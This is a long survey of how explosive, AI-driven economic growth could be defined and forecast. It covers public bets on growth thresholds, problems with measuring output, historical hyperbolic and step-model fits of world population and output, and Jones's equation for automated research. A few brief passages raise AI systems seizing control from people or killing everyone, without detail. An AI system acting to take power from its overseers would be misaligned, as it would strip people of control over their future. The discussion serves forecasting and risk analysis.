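The most carefully specified threshold comes from a bet made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. At the stakes agreed, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%.

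The parties also agreed on a data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and on how to handle borderline cases. They will count only humans in the population, even if official statisticians one day include AI systems. The bet settles as soon as a release shows one qualifying quarter, and later revisions do not reopen it. Although the title mentions AI, the winning condition does not require AI to have caused the growth.

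Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth greatly, has made similar bets on world output. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes one of them, which Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. Caplan asks how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But Barnett needs a rise of only 30%, so part of Caplan's argument is against much faster growth than the bet requires.

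| Proposal | Quantity | Threshold | How long it must last | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | World output | 70–100% a year | No minimum; the shift takes about a decade | About 5% a year |
| Wang | Output | Number of extra doublings | Depends on the period counted | One doubling every 25 years |
| Cotra | Gross world product | About 20–30% a year | No minimum | About a tenth of the threshold |
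| Davidson | Gross world product | More than 30% a year | One year | About 3% a year |
| Nordhaus | Economic output | 20% a year | No minimum | A simulated growth path |
| Christiano | World output | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Four full years | The order of the two doublings |
| The 2026 wager | US real output per person | 15% | One quarter, compared with a year or more earlier | Previous peak |
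| Barnett's bet with Caplan | Gross world product | 30% | One year | Previous yearly peak |

### Fast growth that is not a singularity

If a definition set the threshold at about 10% yearly growth in a single country, China's growth after 1980 would count as a singularity. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades. Thirty years of 10% growth multiplies output more than 17-fold, about as much as 97 years at 3%. Daily life changed enormously for hundreds of millions of people. But China was mostly adopting machines, crops and ways of running factories that richer countries already had. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it slows as a country approaches the technological frontier.

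A threshold of 5% is weaker still. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, one speaker suggests asking when US or world growth will exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. That is a sensible way to compare forecasts of a coming acceleration, but it would fail as a definition of a singularity because both the US and the world economy grew that fast in the mid-1960s.

Guyana is a harder case because it passes even the high thresholds. The country has fewer than a million people and began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019. Its GDP grew by more than 60% in 2022, and by about 20% or more in every year from 2020 to 2024. Requiring fast growth to last, say, three years would not exclude it. Guyana grew this fast because a large export industry started up in a very small economy, and the boom barely affected gross world product.

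Measuring growth for the whole world solves the problem with both countries. China produced about a tenth of world output in 2010, so its growth of about 10% that year added only one percentage point to the world's. But a real acceleration could then go unnoticed for a while. If AI raised growth to 30% in the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, while growth everywhere else stayed at 3%, world growth would be just under 10%, well short of Cotra's range.

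Kokotajlo agreed with a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure, since growth would probably speed up there first. These countries also have little left to copy from others, which rules out most catch-up growth. The 2026 wager uses the United States, so it has both advantages. A very small advanced economy would be a poor choice because one company's accounts can noticeably change its measured output.

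A growth threshold needs a separate rule to exclude recoveries. If output falls from 100 to 75 and then returns to 100, it grows by 33% but only regains its earlier level. US output was about 12% higher in the second quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, largely because the earlier quarter fell in the first months of the Covid pandemic. Moll added the previous-peak rule a day after proposing the wager, to exclude such rebounds. Barnett's bet has a similar rule, but the thresholds set by Hall, Cotra and Davidson do not, so a recovery from a global catastrophe could meet them.

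The previous-peak rule does not exclude a wartime boom. US output per person rose by more than 15% in each of 1941, 1942 and 1943, according to official annual figures, and reached a new peak each time. The wager's quarterly series begins only in 1947, but under the same rule applied to annual figures, all three years would have counted as explosive growth. Nobody would call this a technological singularity, because factories were making aircraft and ammunition, household consumption grew far more slowly, and total output fell by more than a tenth in 1946. To exclude it, a definition would have to require that growth last longer than a war effort, or set a condition on its cause.

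Measuring growth over a longer period can help by ruling out brief booms. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another bet, which Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins if gross world product in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level. Reaching that level in 2044 would take average growth of 7.2% a year. Because the bet measures total growth and not how suddenly it happens, twenty years of moderately fast growth would be enough, even if no single year came near 30%.

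Karnofsky also wins if output falls to half its 2024 level or lower, a possibility that all the growth thresholds miss. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, as expecting growth to stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. In that future, growth would cross no threshold in the table, and Christiano's test would remain unresolved because neither of its two doublings would occur. Karnofsky would technically win, although the terms cancel the payment if either party dies.

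### Whether output measures the change that matters

Computing shows how little a fast-growing technology may add to total output. Nordhaus reports that the speed of the fastest supercomputers grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016, within Hall's range. Over a similar period, from 2000 to 2014, US productivity grew by about 1% a year, after allowing for increases in both labour and capital. Part of the explanation lies in how statisticians add things up. To a close approximation over short periods,

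$$g = s_1g_1 + s_2g_2 + \dots + s_ng_n$$

where *g* is the growth of total output, *g*₁ is the growth in output of one kind of product and *s*₁ is its share of spending. A product that takes 2% of spending and grows by 60% a year adds only 1.2 percentage points. To lift total growth to 30% by itself, it would have to take half of all spending.

Total output can also mislead because it rises with population. Coefficient Giving explains that gross world product is the number of people multiplied by their average income. Doubling the population at the same average income doubles gross world product without making a typical person richer. The 2026 wager uses output per person, which avoids this problem.

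When prices fall sharply, measured growth depends heavily on the choice of price index. Suppose people spend half their income on goods that AI can make and half on services that it cannot, and the AI-made goods become 10,000 times cheaper while incomes and other prices stay the same. The original basket of purchases now costs about half as much, so real income measured with that basket has about doubled. If the goods had become only ten times cheaper, the basket would cost 55% as much and real income would be up by 82%. The further thousandfold fall in price therefore adds only about 18 percentage points to measured growth.

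Modern official series use a chained index, which updates the basket as people's spending changes. If people kept spending half their income on the cheaper goods as their prices fell, a chained index would show a hundredfold rise in real output, because the square root of 10,000 is 100. If this happened within three years, only the chained index would show growth above 30% a year, although the technology and prices are the same in both calculations. A threshold on "real growth" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an index. The parties to the wager specified one by naming a series that uses chained prices.

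Free goods create a different gap, between measured output and the benefit to users. An AI system that answers a legal question for free may replace a $200 consultation. The client is better off, but measured output can fall because it loses the fee and misses most of the value of the free answer. In 2015, Google economist Hal Varian argued that official statistics were missing a burst of productivity from Silicon Valley because they lacked a good way to measure it.

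Nordhaus found evidence that statistics understate growth in several sectors, including mobile phones, and devised a test of how much growth they could be missing. If computers and software were improving faster than the figures show, the companies that use them should be producing more than their measured inputs would explain, and productivity growth should rise outside the technology industry. It had not risen broadly by 2014. This is good evidence against a large hidden acceleration in businesses in those years, but the test cannot detect benefits that reach people at home without passing through a company.

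Life has also changed greatly while measured growth stayed ordinary. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) cites the half-century after 1870, which brought electricity, a consumer society and much faster travel, but no extreme growth figures that its author knew of. A debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* makes the same point about electricity, modern chemistry and computers, which all arrived while US growth stayed around 2% a year. This may be partly because the statistics undervalue new goods. But 2% growth for fifty years also multiplies output 2.7-fold, and people can spend the extra income on different things. A high yearly threshold would miss this kind of transformation even if the figures were perfect.

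Powerful AI could also fail to show up in growth figures for other reasons. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a world in which governments keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, so very capable systems exist without making everyone rich. Kokotajlo worries that people could lose control of the future before growth speeds up at all, since the abilities needed to seize power may differ from those needed to raise output. Someone using a growth threshold to tell when it is too late to act could therefore find out years afterward.

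Some bets depend less on official accounts of output. Caplan agreed to judge Karnofsky's bet by what output "conceptually" was, which would include things that AI systems built in space for their own purposes and never sold. This captures more of what matters, but it relies on one party's judgement and the other's trust. Barnett can also win an earlier bet, with Ted Sanders, if the world's primary energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Energy is measured in physical units, so it needs no price index, but its use need not rise with what people get from it. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the power needed for a given amount of computing fell about ten-trillion-fold between ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and a modern desktop.

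## What history shows about growth that speeds up

In more than sixty years of official statistics, gross world product has never grown by 10% in a year, let alone by 30%. Over a much longer period, though, its growth rate has risen greatly. When everyone lived by foraging, output may have doubled once every 250,000 years. When most people farmed, it doubled about once every thousand years. Its latest doubling took less than twenty years. People who expect growth to pass one of the high thresholds often cite this record.

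People read the history of economic growth in two main ways. One is that the growth rate stayed roughly constant for very long periods and jumped twice, first with farming and then with industry. The other is that the growth rate rose all along, because a larger world economy had more people to improve it. Extending the second reading's smooth curve gives a definite date for a singularity, but a history of jumps is a much weaker guide to when the next one will come.

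### Growth in steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) gave the first reading a mathematical form. Hanson's data came mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so De Long started from population estimates and inferred income per head from the rate of population growth. Hanson replaced the oldest figures and used 54 data points from two million BC to 2000.

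He then treated world output *W* as a sum of exponentials:

$$W(t) = a_1 2^{t/T_1} + a_2 2^{t/T_2} + a_3 2^{t/T_3} + \dots$$

Each term is a growth mode, a long period of roughly constant exponential growth. *T* is its doubling time and *a* sets its size. A mode with a short doubling time can begin as a tiny part of the economy and still overtake the slower modes. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error in 5000 BC counts as much as a 10% error in 1950.

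The simple sum needed a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that matched nothing obvious in history. It seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a sum of two exponentials allows. So Hanson tried another way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A large *a* makes the switch sudden, and an *a* close to zero spreads it over centuries. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

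| Growth mode | Doubling time in the simple sum | Date it became the largest | Doubling time with adjustable transitions | Date it became the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | not needed | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

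Both of Hanson's versions differ from the data by less than 2% on average, while the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, differs by 10%. But each version has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so Hanson's versions should fit more closely. The foraging mode is also based on only three population figures, which are about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million at 750,000 BC and about 4 million at 10,000 BC. Dividing the time between the first and last figures by the number of doublings gives 230,000 years, the same doubling time as in the fitted model.

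Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. In the version he prefers, with adjustable transitions, each mode doubled roughly 145 to 245 times as fast as the one before. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The simple sum, fitted to the same data, gives anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. In a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) had put the range at one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he writes more cautiously that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

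The preferred version has done poorly since 2000. It predicted that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). It also predicted that world growth would reach about 5.5% a year by 2020. Farming and industry were supposed to be equally large that year, and the equation makes output grow at the average of their two rates when they are. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 11% a year, and farming's growth rate is close to zero. The simple sum did well in an earlier test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth for the twentieth century, compared with 22-fold for the preferred version and an actual figure of 37-fold.

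A larger problem is that human history contains only two of these transitions. Hanson gets a third by adding the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, but he concedes that brain size and world output are not directly comparable. Without brain growth, the usual round doubling times of 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years give two speed-ups, of 250-fold and 67-fold. If the next speed-up comes from the same bell curve as those two, on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about two seconds to about 240,000 years. Even the 50% range runs from two weeks to more than four months. This calculation also assumes that there will be another transition.

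The timing of the next growth mode is also uncertain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120.

Growth that speeds up in steps could still reach a mathematical singularity. Roodman observes that an endless series of such revolutions would produce one. If each mode lasted for ten doublings and each new mode were 100 times as fast as the last, the industrial mode would last 150 years, the next a year and a half, and the one after that five and a half days. The whole endless series, starting with industry, would take less than 152 years.

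### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted one smooth curve to almost two thousand years of world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and space. The paper suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A large human population would then resemble a single player in a game against nature, and it would play better as it grew.

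They therefore let growth per head rise with the number of people *N*:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1/k} \cdot N, \qquad N = \frac{K}{\tau^k}$$

The second equation solves the first, and τ is the number of years left until the population becomes infinite. This is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, where the exponent *r* is 1 + 1/*k*.

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster and colleagues checked whether the estimates were independent and dropped any that seemed merely to repeat another. A least-squares fit then gave *k* = 0.990 ± 0.009 and a final date of 2026.87 ± 5.5 years:

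$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{\tau^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7%. Because *k* is so close to 1, this is almost the case *r* = 2, where yearly growth is about one divided by the number of years left. The decimal date is Friday, 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes the exact day as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

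The table compares the formula, worked out for the start of each year, with modern population estimates.

| Year | Years left | Population by the formula | Estimated population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 39.87 | 4.66 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.88 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 10.87 | 16.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 9.1% |
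| 2023 | 3.87 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |

The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive and population growing by less than 1% a year. The forecast was wrong even allowing for its margin of 5.5 years, because the formula still gives 19.5 billion people for 2023 when the singularity is moved to 2032.

The formula's failure appeared in the population's growth rate before it appeared in the population's size. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s it was below the rate that the formula required. But the population had started out above the curve and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct about the number of people, but growth had already been too slow for about a decade.

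Von Foerster and colleagues meant to intensify a debate about birth control, and did not expect an infinite population. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the average family to just over two children. Average births per woman have since fallen from about five to just over two. Some governments used coercion, but births also fell in many countries that never tried it.

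### How output turned into people, and stopped

The 1960 paper hardly explained how more people would produce faster growth. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) supplied a two-part mechanism. First, larger populations produce more ideas, and an idea is not used up when someone adopts it, so one farmer's better plough can spread to all the others. The second part is Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until it has absorbed any gain in food, so technology determines how many people can live.

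In the simplest version, output is *Ap*^α, where *A* is technology, *p* is population and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per head is *Ap*^(α−1). When income rises above a subsistence level *ȳ*, population grows until income falls back to it, which gives

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If everyone has the same chance of coming up with an improvement, technology grows at a rate proportional to population, or *gp*. Population has to keep up with technology, so its own growth rate is

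$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate. This is the case *r* = 2 again, which is very close to the exponent in the 1960 fit.

In the first of his two tests of the model, Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its level and found the two roughly proportional over most of history. This test is weaker than it looks, because a single change in the growth rate could also make growth higher at high levels of population than at low ones. That would happen if population had stood still until 1700 and grown by a constant 2% a year ever since.

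Kremer's second test compares societies that had no contact with one another, so it does not depend on the shape of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, including those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer found that the societies with more people at the start had faster technological change and population growth afterwards, as the mechanism implies. But there are only a few such regions, and the largest also had more animals and plants suitable for farming, which would have helped it even if population size did not matter.

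The loop in Kremer's simplest version works only while extra output leads to extra people. That link broke during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Output began to grow faster than population could, so incomes rose above subsistence and stayed there. Parents in richer countries then chose to have fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it to reconcile the acceleration of world growth over ten thousand years with the steady rate at which income per head in the leading economies has grown for the past 150.

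The blogger Scott Alexander argues more bluntly that the singularity was on its way until about 1960 and was then cancelled. He plotted the doubling time of world output and found that it had been shrinking towards zero, which it would have reached in the early twenty-first century if the trend had continued. In his account, industry replaced extra workers with machines such as tractors, which can do a person's work but cannot invent anything. AI that does research might restore the link between growth and invention. His graph counts time back from 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates the bend, but a plot against the size of the economy shows a similar flattening.

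Falling birth rates explain very well why the population curve failed. They explain less fully why output stopped accelerating, because population kept rising. The world now has about 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so by the simplest version of Kremer's equation, technology should be advancing 2.7 times as fast. There is no sign of that. Ideas may also have become harder to find. If so, restoring the link between output and the number of researchers might not be enough by itself to make growth accelerate.

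### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, who was then at Open Philanthropy, asked whether a smooth acceleration could account for gross world product since 10,000 BC once chance is taken into account. Earlier fits drew a curve and treated every departure from it as an error. In Roodman's model, random shocks enter at each moment and affect all later growth, much as a plague might delay an invention by centuries. Leaving out the mathematical details, the growth rate of output *y* is

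$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^B + \delta + \text{random shocks}$$

Here δ covers steady gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as equipment wearing out. The important number is *B*, the exponent *r* minus 1, so any positive value leads to infinite output. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

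The model fits well, with actual output between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predicted range for most dates. Starting from 2019 output, the median year in which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability under the model that this never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That tiny number depends on the equation being right, and recent growth is a reason to doubt the equation. Without the random shocks and δ, output on a curve with *B* = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 must have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% over the previous two decades. The forecast starts from the level of output in 2019 and does not account for how slowly output had been growing. Starting the same equation from 3.7% growth moves the singularity to the late 2060s, and growth would still have to start accelerating immediately.

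Roodman does not expect infinite output and says the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He still offers two ways to take it seriously. Output may be heading for a very large increase, most plausibly because of AI, or growth may destroy something it depends on and end in collapse. In both cases, the world economy would be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Roodman also points out that in standard growth models, steady growth appears only when the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. If people, capital and technology all depend on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Yet income per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even as population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman therefore finds this steadiness harder to explain than acceleration. It may be a pause of a century or two in a long acceleration,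 or the start of a slowdown. His point about theory is fair, but the lack of good explanations for steady growth is only weak evidence that it will end.

### A hyperbola that begins in 1700

Sixty-five years after the original paper, Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, fitted the population curve again with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. His method makes a hyperbola easy to recognise, because if the population *N* is proportional to one over the time left before the singularity, then 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity.

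For population since the Industrial Revolution, that line is nearly straight and reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date. Before 1700 the picture is different. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then sped up gently until 1700. Yakovenko fits both of these periods with a growth rate that has a constant part and a part that rises with population:

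$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{N}{C}$$

This curve also reaches infinity, but not until 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which moved the projected date to the twenty-first century. Yakovenko attributes the faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels.

Yakovenko's figures undercut a claim in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. On Yakovenko's figures, someone who extended the curve in 1700 would have been wrong by eleven centuries. His refit therefore combines the two readings of history, since growth sped up before industry, but industry also brought a jump that the earlier curve did not predict.

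From about 2000, actual population falls below the hyperbola. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is so steep because his equation makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, which the data don't require. United Nations estimates, which run slightly above the World Bank series he used, have already passed 8.23 billion. The UN's central projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s.

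### Whether the data can tell steps from a curve

Most of these fits depend on the same few guesses about the distant past. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, traces where the figures come from. Kremer relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of past output are among the most widely used, drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500. De Long took figures from the atlas by way of Kremer, and Hanson got them from De Long. When a step model and a smooth model both fit such data, the fits are weak evidence of what happened.

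Combining population estimates from different sources can also create false surges. A chart of US Census Bureau figures shows world population surging around 500 BC. In his blog post *World population 500BC*, the economist Jason Collins traced the surge to one data point. The atlas had no figure for 400 BC, so the Bureau took one from another author, whose estimates were higher throughout. When the sources are separated, the surge becomes a gentle rise. Even for 1950, the estimates the Bureau collected range from 2.4 to 2.56 billion.

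Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed this evidence in detail in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He asked whether the growth rate had been rising with the size of the economy since the start of farming, or had changed once, around the Industrial Revolution. He found very little support for the long acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BC all traced back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

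One guess can greatly change the result of a growth calculation. Kremer's series, which Jones (1999) also used in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, gives a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500.

| Population assumed for the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
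| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Growth sped up long before industrialization if the first figure is right, but slowed down if the second is. Other published estimates for that date are 300 million or more, so an error of this size is possible. Paul Christiano, who defended the smooth reading in the discussion below Garfinkel's post, accepted that the figures for the year 1 were too uncertain to show an acceleration.

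Garfinkel also estimated how strongly growth depended on population up to 1700, using an exponent that works like Roodman's *B*. The result ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes the value of 1 in Kremer's model. The range includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and 0.4, which would lead to a singularity. The pre-industrial figures are too poor to show which of these is right.

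Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting how many radiocarbon-dated remains survive from each period. Many of the resulting graphs show a burst of growth in a region at about the time intensive farming began there. Garfinkel took this as mild evidence that growth sped up in steps, but he thought there was about a one in three chance that such data cannot help with the question at all. Christiano objected that random variation around a smooth acceleration would produce similar bursts, and that one can always draw a dividing line just before a burst.

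Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value. Rejecting an exponent of 1 does not rule out accelerating growth, because any exponent above zero eventually leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. Roodman also asked for an explicit account of the errors, since without one it is unclear what it means for one curve to fit better than another. He conceded that his own model had some trouble with the Industrial Revolution. Fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. This is some evidence for a jump, but it is weak because one-in-ten events are fairly common.

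Because the data are so inconclusive, Garfinkel emphasised what historians know about how economies worked. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, although China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced. If more people meant more ideas and little else mattered, China should have industrialised first. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which limited how much anyone could produce. Bad institutions can also hold back growth in a country of any size, as they have in North Korea. Removing one of these barriers could make growth jump without a long acceleration beforehand.

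Christiano answered that the many separate differences Garfinkel had named between farming and industrial societies would normally produce gradual change, unless something made them all shift together. He also thought a smooth curve should be the default because it has fewer adjustable numbers, and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the records are better. Garfinkel replied that even those records are guesses for much of the world, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost. He leaned towards a jump around the Industrial Revolution, but considered smooth acceleration about equally plausible.

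A third possibility is that growth within each period is slower than exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that productivity (output after allowing for labour and capital) rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly falls. In the paper's model of the distant past, the yearly increase stays constant for a time and occasionally changes. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared the two forms statistically across countries and periods and also favoured equal additions over exponential growth. These results concern productivity rather than total output, which also depends on population and investment. But if they are right, productivity growth will not take an economy past a high threshold unless the yearly addition becomes much larger.

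### From the record to a forecast

Whichever reading is correct, growth need not stay at 3% a year. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue at its past rate would have been badly wrong. Karnofsky uses this argument in *A note on historical economic growth* to say that the prediction of a coming explosion in growth should not have to meet an extreme burden of proof. He thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if growth had risen in steps, but would still hold, because Hanson's steps also point to a dramatic acceleration this century. Garfinkel partly agrees, and thinks that after two jumps a simple rule of thumb would give better than even odds of at least one more.

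That rule of thumb gives no date for the next jump, and any estimate depends heavily on whether time is counted in years or in doublings of output. In Hanson's simple sum, farming was the largest mode for about 6,400 years, during which output doubled seven or eight times. Output has already doubled about as many times under industry. The next jump is therefore due about now if jumps become likely after a certain number of doublings, but it may be thousands of years away if they become likely after a certain number of years. Christiano prefers to count doublings because he thinks change comes faster when the economy grows faster. That is reasonable if growth itself creates the conditions for the next jump, but two past cases are too few to establish that it does.

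Recorded growth has also stayed far below the thresholds that writers on AI have proposed. In Hanson's simple sum, even the industrial mode grows by less than 5% a year, and the rise to that rate from about 1% took more than a century. There is therefore no historical example of a world economy growing by 20% or 30% a year, and no historical evidence about how long such growth could last.

The old acceleration cannot simply resume, because extra output no longer leads to extra people. A forecast that extends the old curve needs to include something other than population growth that turns extra output into extra ideas.

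## Whether automated research can keep progress speeding up

Research by machines could restore the link between output and ideas. The argument that it would make progress speed up has three premises: machines can do research, their number grows as technology improves, and returns to research do not fall fast enough to cancel the gain. Returns to research are the extra progress that comes from more research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Machine researchers take the place of people in Kremer's model, but copying a program takes minutes rather than the decades needed to raise and educate a scientist.

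### Jones's research equation

Economists usually express the premise about returns with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

In work on AI, *A* usually stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a given amount of computing can do. *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponents are Ord's, with λ for the effect of extra researchers and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 41% faster if λ is 0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2 to the power β, so any β above zero slows growth.

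Human research has avoided this slowdown by recruiting more people. AI research could recruit from its own results. If AI systems do all the research, the number of researchers is the stock of computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the software, or *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{growth rate of } A = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

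Even if no chips are added, the growth rate rises with *A* whenever λ exceeds β. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ − β and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the one before when λ − β is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long when it is −0.2. The table shows these two cases and two others, all starting with a doubling that takes one year.

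| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.76 | 3.9 years | 3.5 weeks |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 3 months |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20.2 years | 4 years |

Many papers state the condition as λ/β > 1. They often call this ratio *r*, while Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. Progress speeds up if the ratio is above 1, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference λ − β.

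The equation also assumes that AI companies keep using all their machine researchers to improve AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates the effect of moving some of them to other work, such as safety research or medicine. Moving a fixed share only delays the acceleration. To hold growth to a steady exponential, the share has to rise with capability. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the share would have to reach 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

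### Measuring the returns

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives an estimate of their ratio. If technology has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just made up for ideas becoming harder to find. In Jones's equation this means

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

where *g_A* is the growth rate of technology and *g_L* is the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is above 1 if technology has grown faster than the effort that went into it.

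Ideas get harder to find, but progress can still speed up if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs. The best-known evidence of the growing difficulty is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is compatible with the premise about returns, because density doubled about twenty times over the same period, while the number of researchers doubled only a little over four times. The ratio of density doublings to researcher doublings is therefore close to 5. For the US economy, the same paper puts β at about 3, which gives a ratio of about a third if λ is 1.

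For AI software, the ratio is much closer to the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a measure of research effort. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out values below 1.

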